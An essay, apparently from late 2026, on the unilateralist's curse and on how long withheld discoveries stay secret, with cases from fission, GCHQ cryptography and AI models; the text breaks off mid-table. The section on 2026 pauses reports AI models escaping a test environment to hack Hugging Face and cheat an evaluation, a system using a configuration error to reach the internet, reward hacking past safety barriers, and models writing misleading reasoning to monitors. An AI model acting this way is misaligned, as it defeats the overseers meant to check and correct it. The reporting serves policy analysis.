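A project can go ahead against most people's judgment even if nobody involved is corrupt. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty countries that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits exceed the drawbacks and sprays, cooling the planet for everyone. When any one member of a group can act for all, the most optimistic member decides, a problem Bostrom and his coauthors call the unilateralist's curse.

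Suppose a project would do more harm than good, and n groups judge it independently. Each has a probability p of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. The chance that one group holds back is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them do is that number multiplied by itself n times. So the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each group has a 5% chance of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is about 40% with ten groups and 64% with twenty.

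Bostrom and colleagues derive p, the chance that a group thinks the project worthwhile, from the size of people's errors. Each group's estimate is the project's true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, p is 16%. With four such groups, the chance that at least one will proceed is about 50%. A much more harmful project is less likely to proceed, because a group would have to make a much bigger mistake to favour it.

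This arithmetic supports Wiener's pessimism. If one of the twenty groups swears never to do the work and keeps its word, the chance that somebody does it falls only from 64% to 62%.

It also supports a rule that each group should defer to the others. If ten groups vote and all obey the majority, the project goes ahead wrongly only when at least six make the same mistake. With p = 0.05 and independent errors, the chance of that is about three in a million, compared with 40% when each group acts alone. Real groups read the same papers and share blind spots, so the true benefit would be much smaller. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance would be 5% with or without a vote, the same as for a single group.

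Bostrom and colleagues suggest that when groups cannot vote, each should imagine how a vote would turn out, or demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of their model with four groups, each should proceed only if its estimate of a project's value is at least one standard deviation above zero. Groups can also obey existing laws, but this may recreate the problem between countries, because the country with the highest opinion of a project is the most likely to permit it.

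A rule of deference has to specify who is in the group. Limiting the vote to those able to do the work leaves out people who thought it too dangerous and never acquired the ability, which makes the vote more likely to favour going ahead. The rule must also avoid blocking good projects too easily. If any of ten members can veto a good project, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly objecting, someone will block it about 40% of the time. A moratorium that needs unanimous consent to end could therefore last too long.

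Joseph Rotblat's decisions in 1939 show how easily private restraint can fail. He realised that uranium fission might make an enormously powerful explosion possible, and at first decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom et al., this started Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later decided that he had overestimated the German threat. Other physicists may have been keeping the same secret, but they could not know about or consult one another.

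The chief objection to deference is that much past progress came from dissidents whom most contemporaries opposed. Bostrom and colleagues admit that the world might therefore not have been better off if people had always deferred. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that scholars benefited from a push towards independence because they had deferred to authority far too much. The objection is weaker for irreversible acts, because later scientists can correct a maverick's false theory but may be unable to recall a released organism.

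### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists tried collective deference in 1974, soon after they learned to combine DNA from different organisms. A committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including some that would put genes from tumour viruses into bacteria, until they could discuss the risks together. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in California in February 1975. Participants there broadly agreed to resume most of the work under guidelines that matched the precautions to the danger, but to keep postponing some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines in 1976 and made them a condition of its grants.

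Several circumstances made this restraint unusually easy. Few laboratories had mastered the technique, and many of the people who might have broken the moratorium had helped to arrange it. The wait was a matter of months, with a meeting already planned, and they had no products on the market to lose. Academic biologists also earn their reputations by publishing, so anyone who broke the moratorium could hardly have claimed credit for the work without revealing the breach.

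That last safeguard did not restrain people who didn't intend to publish. The Asilomar organisers kept biological weapons off the agenda, and the Soviet Union was expanding its secret programme in the same years. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that scientists who work openly can agree to a short pause, but much weaker evidence about a permanent ban, or about governments and companies that work in secret.

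### The warning about mirror bacteria

Biologists have since proposed an indefinite restraint on creating mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules have a left-handed and a right-handed form, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the opposite forms, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of them. Immune systems, predators and viruses might fail to attack such a bacterium because they recognise molecules largely by shape.

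In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about mirror organisms in the journal *Science*. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, they also published a 299-page technical report and estimated that a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Several of them had hoped to make one eventually, but changed their minds after doing the analysis. УНІАН's *Дзеркальні бактерії можуть наражати на небезпеку все життя на Землі* reports their conclusion that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that they would not be exceptionally dangerous. They asked funders not to support such projects, but wanted supervised research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful for longer-lasting drugs.

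Support grew in 2025. ECOticias reports that meetings took place in Paris and Manchester, UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium on mirror cells, and two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, refused to pay for work aimed at creating them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organisation, recommended starting with a code of conduct and voluntary promises by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.

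In July 2026 RAND published a fuller plan, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026). RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) states the aim as a world in which every actor capable of creating mirror life chooses not to. Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* summarises the reasoning. The first successful experiment might also make containment impossible, so governments cannot wait and learn from mistakes. Secrecy is unworkable because the materials and skills exist all over the world, and it would also feed suspicion. The RAND researchers therefore want the United States to work openly with its rivals, above all China, because an agreement among allies alone might provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

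They expect that some people may still try, perhaps because they reject the warnings, believe they can control the organism, or want it as a weapon. The first two reasons are honest errors of the kind that drives the unilateralist's curse, and shared evidence may correct them. Stopping people who want a weapon requires enforcement. Publicising the danger could attract such people, but funders can't refuse to pay for the research because of a danger they don't know about.

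The restraint appears to be holding so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that those who issued the warning do not believe anyone is now pursuing mirror bacteria, though the RAND summary notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. But researchers give up very little by holding back while nobody can make the organism and the useful molecules stay legal. Their restraint will be better tested when a laboratory is a year from success. РБК-Україна's *Дзеркальне життя* identifies the mirror ribosome as a likely point of conflict. A mirror version of the ribosome, the structure that builds proteins in cells, could make mirror proteins for drugs, but it would also be a direct step towards a living mirror cell.

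The science is also unsettled. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* notes that, according to British government advisers, the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system might also make it harder for it to infect ordinary cells. Specialists met again in Singapore on 28 September 2026.

### How often people forgo technologies

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, thinks people hold back from valuable technologies much more often than sceptics suppose. Sceptics can argue that people give up a technology only when it is distant or useless, since mirror life is probably at least a decade away. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. From the 1970s to the 2000s, American regulators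 banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries have barely pursued genetic changes to human embryos, even though they have no explicit agreement to hold back and such changes might make a country more competitive. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies.

Grace also argues that economic pressure is often weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

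Grace also doesn't think coordination requires a world government, since people also act alike because they share a belief or fear disapproval. If developers came to believe that a particular AI would probably kill them too, they would have no reason to build it, even without a treaty. That depends on persuading them, and Grace acknowledges the objection that many AI researchers are hard to persuade.

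The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas made a related argument from history in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Countries undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons designed to spread radioactive dust. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built. Maas thinks people overlook such cases because unbuilt weapons are less memorable than those that exist. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned idea could never have worked.

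Not every case on these lists is evidence of restraint. Maas attributes some abandoned projects to cost, bureaucratic infighting or a belief that the technology would not work. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as dangerous, and a government that already had missiles had little use for them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases but says many still need much more analysis. Cases confined to one country also don't test the transfer claim, since a delay in the United States may only have given another country the lead. Human cloning and embryo editing are better evidence because many countries that could have pursued them held back.

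The strep vaccine raises a different objection, which is that caution can also lead to deaths. A successful vaccine twenty years earlier might have saved a great many lives. Grace herself describes much of this restraint as probably excessive. Her examples show that people can slow a valuable technology, but they don't show that people choose well which technologies to slow.

Grace also lists the objection that delay is futile because it can't last for ever. She answers that people too often treat a weak force as irresistible and an imperfect rule as worthless. The earlier arithmetic partly supports her, since a halt can be useful without binding every group, but it does need to bind the least careful ones. If a halt binds eighteen of twenty groups and the other two each have a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead, the risk falls from 64% to about 10%. If those two are reckless, with a 30% chance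 each, the risk is still 51%.

Maas accepts that AI is a hard case for restraint. Governments have found it easier to abandon projects that took many years and earned nothing along the way, or that a single institution controlled. AI developers can sell each new model, and many companies compete to build the next one.

### Calls and pauses in 2026

AI developers began to ask for shared limits in 2026. Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026) reports that 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create tools for regulating the pace of development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network explained that the signatories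 wanted to be able to pause if necessary.

Amodei went further in September, in an essay entitled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They've Built Something So Dangerous They Can't Control* (2026) quotes him as writing that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, but that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it.

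OpenAI did stop some work. In July, Hugging Face's security team had struggled to analyse the commands of intruders that turned out to be OpenAI's own models. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* recounts that the models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Infobae reports that OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal system used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 18 November it said that it now required stronger evidence during training that a model was behaving as intended.

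These pauses are evidence that a leading company will accept delay. But each was short, OpenAI decided for itself when to resume, and no competitor had to stop with it. By Wiener's reasoning, such a pause mostly gives other developers time to catch up. It can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix a fault that would have caused harm.

On 22 November Pachocki called for "common limits" across the industry, which developers could exceed only as they came to better understand how their models behave. Altman endorsed the proposal. If all the leading companies accepted such limits, none would lose its position by obeying them, which would remove much of the pressure that, in the race model, leads teams to cut corners.

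Two days later Axios published a report citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Infobae's account, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. The sources described two technical problems. Developers train models by rewarding success on tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, even by getting around safety barriers. Researchers had also monitored models by reading their written reasoning, but the most advanced models now show less of it and sometimes write misleading versions. Some employees thought these problems could be solved, while others wanted to stop training new models.

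Companies could take a middle course and keep future models for internal use. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports researchers' warning that internal use is also risky, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The July escape happened before OpenAI had released the more capable of the models involved. If only release were limited, companies could also still use their best models to build better ones, so the race could continue out of public view. Anthropic said it was willing to hold back even to its own disadvantage and had delayed the early training of a recent model to strengthen security. As of 24 November, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had announced that it would stop releasing models.

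### What verification would require

A company that stops needs to know that its rivals have stopped too. Joy thought checking is harder when forbidden work looks like legitimate work. Nuclear tests were comparatively easy to monitor because they released measurable radioactivity, but training a dangerous AI model looks much like any other heavy use of computers. The largest training runs need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so an outsider can often find the data centre, but can't see whether its machines are training a new model or serving customers.

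An agreement on common limits would need at least the following:

1. A limit that outsiders can measure, such as the amount of computation in a training run or a score on agreed tests.
2. A record of the data centres able to exceed it.
3. Inspectors who can examine how companies use those data centres and test models before release, including models meant only for internal use.
4. Penalties large enough to outweigh the advantage of cheating.
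5. Participation by every country with developers near the limit.

Any measure of this kind would need regular revision. If researchers learn to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, a fixed limit on computation becomes ten times too high. Tests have a different weakness, since a model that hides its reasoning might also hide what it can do.

Inspectors also have less time to catch a quick project. Suppose they have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret violation. A project that takes three years has about a 34% chance of escaping them (0.7³), while one that takes six months has about an 84% chance. A state would probably need many years to build a mirror cell, but a company with a finished data centre might need only months to train a model beyond the limit.

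Most of this does not yet exist for AI. Inc. Russia points out that no binding agreement covers the industry and that outsiders cannot assess the unreleased models. OpenAI has built a system called Control Room to monitor and quickly stop computing jobs that its models run, but this is a company checking itself. Tom's Hardware (*Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are*) describes the technology executives' promise at the White House as a commitment to "self-police". It also reports that a Democratic congresswoman has called for a ban on artificial superintelligence and that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison sentences for anyone caught developing it. An American law could bind every developer in the United States, but Chinese developers would be bound only if China passed a similar law or signed an agreement.

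Joy foresaw that companies would resist inspections because inspectors might see their trade secrets, and he suggested new protections for intellectual property in return. He also wanted scientists and engineers to report violations even if they suffered greatly for it. The employees who spoke to Axios did something similar, but anonymously and through a journalist, so nobody outside the companies could check what they said.

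## How long withheld knowledge stays withheld

The transfer claim starts from the premise that other people can do the work. Given enough time, they nearly always can, so the important question is how long they take. Keeping a secret may not be worth the trouble if it lasts only three weeks, but after twenty years the danger may have passed. Historians can work out some of these delays almost to the day, and several organisations now measure them for AI models.

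### A model of rediscovery

Suppose m groups are capable of finding a withheld result, and each finds it at a rate of k per year. If the groups work independently and the rate never changes, the chance that none of them has the result after t years is e^(−mkt). The expected wait until the first success is:

1/(m × k)

If ten groups each have a rate of 0.1 per year, the expected wait is one year; with two such groups, it is five years. Actual waits vary widely. With ten groups, the secret has an even chance of coming out within about eight months and a 37% chance of lasting more than a year.

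The formula leaves out theft. If spies succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year, the expected wait with two groups falls from five years to two and a half, because the two rates add together.

It also leaves out hints, which raise k by steering researchers away from dead ends. The biggest hint is often that an answer exists. Wiener thought knowing this was worth about half the work, which, taken literally, would double k. News of a success also attracts newcomers, which raises m. If eight more groups join the original two, and all ten work at the doubled rate of 0.2, the expected wait is six months.

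Another group that finds a withheld result may also keep it secret. OpenAI and Anthropic separately found the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, and both are withholding their methods. If only half of the capable groups would publish, the expected wait until someone does is twice as long as if all of them would.

Nobody knows m and k in advance, and k usually rises as instruments and computers improve. Past cases show how long the wait was.

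### Silence about fission

In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported from Berlin that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. Fission was therefore public from the start, but physicists did not yet know whether a splitting nucleus released neutrons. If it released enough, they could split other nuclei and start a chain reaction.

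In 1939, Leo Szilard wanted to keep Germany from learning whether uranium fission releases neutrons. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to suggest that physicists might have to withhold such results. In March he and Walter Zinn detected the neutrons at Columbia University, as did Enrico Fermi's group there. Both teams sent papers to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to hold them.

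Joliot-Curie, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski had published their own experiment in *Nature* on 18 March. At the end of the month, the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris on Szilard's behalf to ask the French to hold back further papers. Joliot-Curie replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American journalists had already heard about related work in February. The Columbia papers appeared in mid-April. A week later the French group published an estimate that each fission released about 3.5 neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but either number made a chain reaction plausible.

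German physicists reacted within days. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the army about a possible new explosive, and others in Göttingen alerted the education ministry. The Columbia teams had held their papers for about a month, and the French publication made that delay largely pointless. Szilard probably could not have gained much more time even if Joliot-Curie had agreed, because the experiment took a few weeks with ordinary equipment, and Georgy Flyorov, a young physicist in Leningrad, was getting similar results with a colleague that spring. In the model's terms, both m and k were high.

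American physicists kept silent for longer once the war had begun. In June 1940 Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson published their discovery of element 93, neptunium, and British physicists protested that the paper might help Germany. A committee under Gregory Breit then began reviewing fission papers for the journals. It had no legal power, but most authors agreed to delay publication.

Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to hold back a paper suggesting that the common form of uranium could be turned into a new element, now called plutonium, that would split easily. The paper did not appear until 1946. But in July 1940, within two months of Turner's submission, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker gave the German army a report containing much the same idea. Egon Bretscher and Norman Feather, two physicists in Cambridge, also reached it independently. Experts could easily rediscover the idea, but producing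 plutonium took enormous effort, and Germany never managed it.

The silence also revealed that there was something to hide. In 1940 Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak had reported that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found that none had, and that the leading American researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to resume its own research.

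Flyorov was right, but his letter may not have changed much. In 1941 Soviet spies had obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb, and the government had that intelligence when it restarted the research in September 1942. But his inference shows that a sudden halt in publication can be a hint. The halt is harder to notice if authors keep publishing harmless work on the subject.

### The disputed graphite measurements

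A reactor like those under study in 1940 needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. That spring at Columbia, Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that graphite would probably work. Szilard pressed them to withhold the measurement. Fermi thought this was absurd but gave in.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in Heidelberg and concluded that graphite absorbed too many neutrons, probably because his samples contained impurities. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a Norwegian plant that the Allies sabotaged and bombed.

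How much Szilard's secrecy hindered the German project is uncertain. Fermi's figures might have led Bothe to recheck his own, and the physicist Hans Bethe argued in *The German Uranium Project* (2000) that Bothe's error was a serious setback for the German work. But another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, told the army in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result. The historian Mark Walker wrote in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) that officials understood purer graphite might work but thought it would cost too much, while heavy water seemed to be available. In 1942 the army also decided against an industrial effort to build a bomb, because it did not expect one in time to affect the war.

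If Walker is right, the withheld measurement made little difference. But the case shows another gap in the simple model, which assumes that every capable group keeps trying. A group that wrongly believes the answer is no has a k close to zero until someone corrects it, so withholding a result can work best against a rival who has already made a mistake.

### The spread of the atomic bomb

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, a little over four years later. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime research, had thought a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, said it could take as long as twenty. Weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date was 1953.

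Espionage helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both worked at the Los Alamos laboratory, separately passed on descriptions of the plutonium bomb, which Soviet designers copied closely. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that without this intelligence the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952. On that estimate, espionage shortened a six- or seven-year effort by about two years.

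The Soviet Union spent most of the remaining time on industry. It was short of uranium and did not start its first experimental reactor until December 1946. It then had to build much larger reactors and a plant for extracting plutonium. The Smyth Report, published by the Americans, identified which methods of producing bomb material had worked, so Soviet engineers had less doubt about which ones to invest in.

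Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, although many more have the scientists to design one. In 1964 what is now Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory tested how well secrecy protected the design by asking a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design an atomic bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had produced a design that experts judged credible. Nobody built it, and the physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible. But the result suggests that the slow spread of nuclear weapons owes more to scarce materials, treaties and political choice than to secrecy about the design.

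### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

The effects of secrecy, theft and industry are hard to separate in the case of the bomb. Public-key cryptography, discovered at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, is a better test of secrecy alone, because it needed hardly any equipment and there is no evidence that anyone stole it.

In January 1970 James Ellis wrote a secret report showing that two people could in principle exchange private messages without first sharing a key. Nearly everyone had assumed this was impossible. Neither Ellis nor his colleagues could find a practical mathematical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined GCHQ, heard about the problem and solved it in an evening. Early in 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson found a different method.

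Academic researchers soon made the same discoveries. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a less efficient way to agree on a key in public. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in November 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. The following spring Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found the system now known as RSA, which is essentially the same as Cocks's.

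GCHQ's secrecy therefore kept the idea of public-key cryptography out of print for nearly seven years, Cocks's method for about three and a half, and Williamson's for less than three. For the next twenty years, it hid only the fact that GCHQ had made these discoveries first. The agency disclosed this in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died, when public-key cryptography already protected purchases on the web.

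A wait of nearly seven years suggests a combined rediscovery rate, mk, of about 0.15 a year. But one wait is very weak evidence about a rate, and anything from about 0.01 to 0.4 a year is reasonably compatible with it. One famous case is therefore a poor guide to how long the next secret will last.

Secrecy may also have slowed GCHQ. Almost four years passed between Ellis's report and Cocks's method, compared with about five months between Diffie and Hellman's paper and RSA. Luck played a part in both, but Diffie and Hellman had published the problem for any interested mathematician to work on, while Ellis could show it only to colleagues with clearance. GCHQ made little practical use of the discovery in those years, partly because computers were slow, so it is hard to say what Britain gained.

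### The replication of GPT-2

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the largest version. On 22 August, 27 weeks later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen released a copy with the same number of parameters. They had recently finished master's degrees in computer science at Brown University. They gathered web pages like those OpenAI had described, adapted the code of another published model, and used about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing from Google.

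Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had tried before them. In June he announced that he had made his own version and intended to release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, and his model turned out to be weaker than the original. His restraint delayed a public copy by about two months at most, because other people were already working on one.

OpenAI released its own full model 11 weeks after Gokaslan and Cohen released theirs. The company had described the method in a paper, which left little to discover, so anyone with some skill and $50,000 could train a copy. Today's leading models cost much more to develop, so far fewer groups could copy one from scratch, but those that could are large companies already trying to match each other.

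### How far behind open-weight models are

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones shows how long a closed developer's lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026. Epoch combines results from many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. If the open model's score must be strictly higher than the closed model's, the lag grows to six months. An earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

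Epoch AI thinks these figures may understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models, and outsiders can measure the gap only from a model's release.

Cyber capability matters more here, since developers have withheld models because of it. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. On these tasks, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June, matched closed models from four months earlier. AISI also tested whether models could carry out a whole attack on a simulated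 company network, in 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

The institute had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. It gave less weight to the network results because it had fewer such tests, and the networks had no active defenders. It probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its set-up for them. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found similar lags for GLM-5.2, of about four months in cyber capability and six months overall.

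Later estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones differ. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index and found a much shorter lag. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a publicly available closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December.

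The estimates differ partly because they measure the lag at different times. The lag is shortest on the day a new open model appears and grows until a better one replaces it. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Raschka's shorter figures describe release days, while Epoch AI's four months is an average over every day, including days when the best open model was already old. The measures also use different tests, so they do not show whether the lag is now growing or shrinking.

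A model that is months behind can also be only slightly less capable. The testing company Vals had models break into simulated company networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a WIRED report, a restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder of two scenarios, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 and DeepSeek 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker using DeepSeek could afford many more failed attempts.

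People without a data centre wait longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year. But rival companies may need only weeks. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in cyber capability from two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both in April 2026. The open-weight lag therefore measures how long a capability stays with companies that control access to it, and the first company's exclusive lead is often much shorter.

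### How distillation shortens the lag

A developer that withholds its weights usually still sells the model's answers, and competitors can train their own models on them. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* notes that such a copy can acquire much of the stronger model's performance at a lower cost. Distillation usually works like this:

1. The copier prepares many questions in the areas it wants to improve, such as programming.
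2. It sends them to the stronger model and stores the answers, including any reasoning the model displays.
3. It discards poor answers, for instance programs that do not run.
4. It trains its own model to reproduce the answers that are left.

Distillation saves time because the copier skips much of the search for good answers. A model that learns by trial and error may need hundreds of attempts to solve one hard problem, while a stronger model can supply a worked solution at the first request. DeepSeek compared the two approaches in its January 2025 report on its R1 model. It trained one version of a medium-sized model by trial and error and another on answers from R1. The version trained by trial and error solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the distilled version solved 73%. This was a legitimate use of distillation because DeepSeek was distilling its own model.

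In the rediscovery model, distillation raises k for everyone who can query the stronger AI model. It cannot start until that AI model is available, which helps explain why copiers stay behind. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quotes Amodei as saying that distillation cannot give China AI as good as or better than that of the United States, but can bring it "to within a few months". He also argued that distillation lets Chinese developers build better models than their limited supply of chips would ordinarily allow.

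Anthropic has told a US Senate committee that the Chinese company Alibaba carried out the "largest known distillation attack" on its Claude models, according to Mint. Anthropic is a competitor of Alibaba, and its accusation, even if true, does not show how much distillation helped Chinese developers catch up. They also have skilled researchers and can read everything that others publish.

A model trained to copy a closed model learns only from the answers it can get. If the closed model refuses to write attacks, those answers contain few examples of them. This may be one reason Kimi K3 did badly at writing exploits, and The Decoder also suggested distillation as a possible explanation. Restricting a dangerous capability to a few vetted customers should therefore slow copying as well as misuse. Developers can also hide the model's reasoning or block accounts that send suspicious numbers of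 questions, but both measures make the service less useful to some honest customers.

### What a few months are worth

Suppose defenders get a tool for finding software flaws five months before attackers do, and need eight months with it to repair their systems. If defenders start at once, attackers will have the tool for three months before the repairs are finished, compared with eight months if everyone had received it on the same day. If defenders wait until attackers have the tool, they will still be exposed for eight months, and the five-month head start will only have postponed that exposure.

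Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, which began in April 2026 as Project Glasswing, resembles this example. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had similar models. By late September an open model, GLM-5.3, could also build complete attacks without human help, and simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, so they were in effect assessing their own company's decision. Their comparison also covers only one ability, and GLM-5.3 is further behind overall on Epoch AI's cyber index.

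Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August Z.ai postponed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. A developer can fix faults in its own model in two weeks, but that is very little time for everyone else who has to repair software.

Some evidence suggests that defenders used the months Anthropic gave them. Mediafax reproduces a social media post about a paper that compared 13 large American companies with early access to Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology companies that could not use it. The 13 disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. But compared with 26 large companies outside China, the increase was only about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13, which may already have been unusually good at security, and the paper counted disclosed flaws rather than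 repaired ones.

Finding a flaw early helps only if users get the fix in time. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. If a fix is public for a few weeks before users install it, an attacker with modest funds can now use it to find the flaw.

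Large technology companies can also act much faster than most organisations that depend on them. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, who opposes the open release of dangerous capabilities, calls that overstated and notes that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. Delangue has a point where one company can update everyone's software automatically. But a hospital with old equipment that can't be updated gains little from a five-month delay, even if browser makers use it well.

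Amodei expects defence against biological threats to take years, so a delay of a few months would cover only a small part of that time. It could still be useful if each new model were released under restrictions and defenders always stayed a few months ahead, but they would have to keep that up for years.

### Time bought in eight cases

The cases below are a biased sample, because they include only secrets that have come out. Nobody outside GCHQ could have counted Ellis's discovery before 1997, and some results may still be secret after decades. Famous failures of secrecy therefore make it look less durable than it is. Secrecy also did not cause all of the delay in these cases, since the Soviet Union spent much of its four years building factories.

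| What people withheld | Time bought | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Columbia's evidence of spare neutrons from fission, 1939 | About a month | The French group published its own results |
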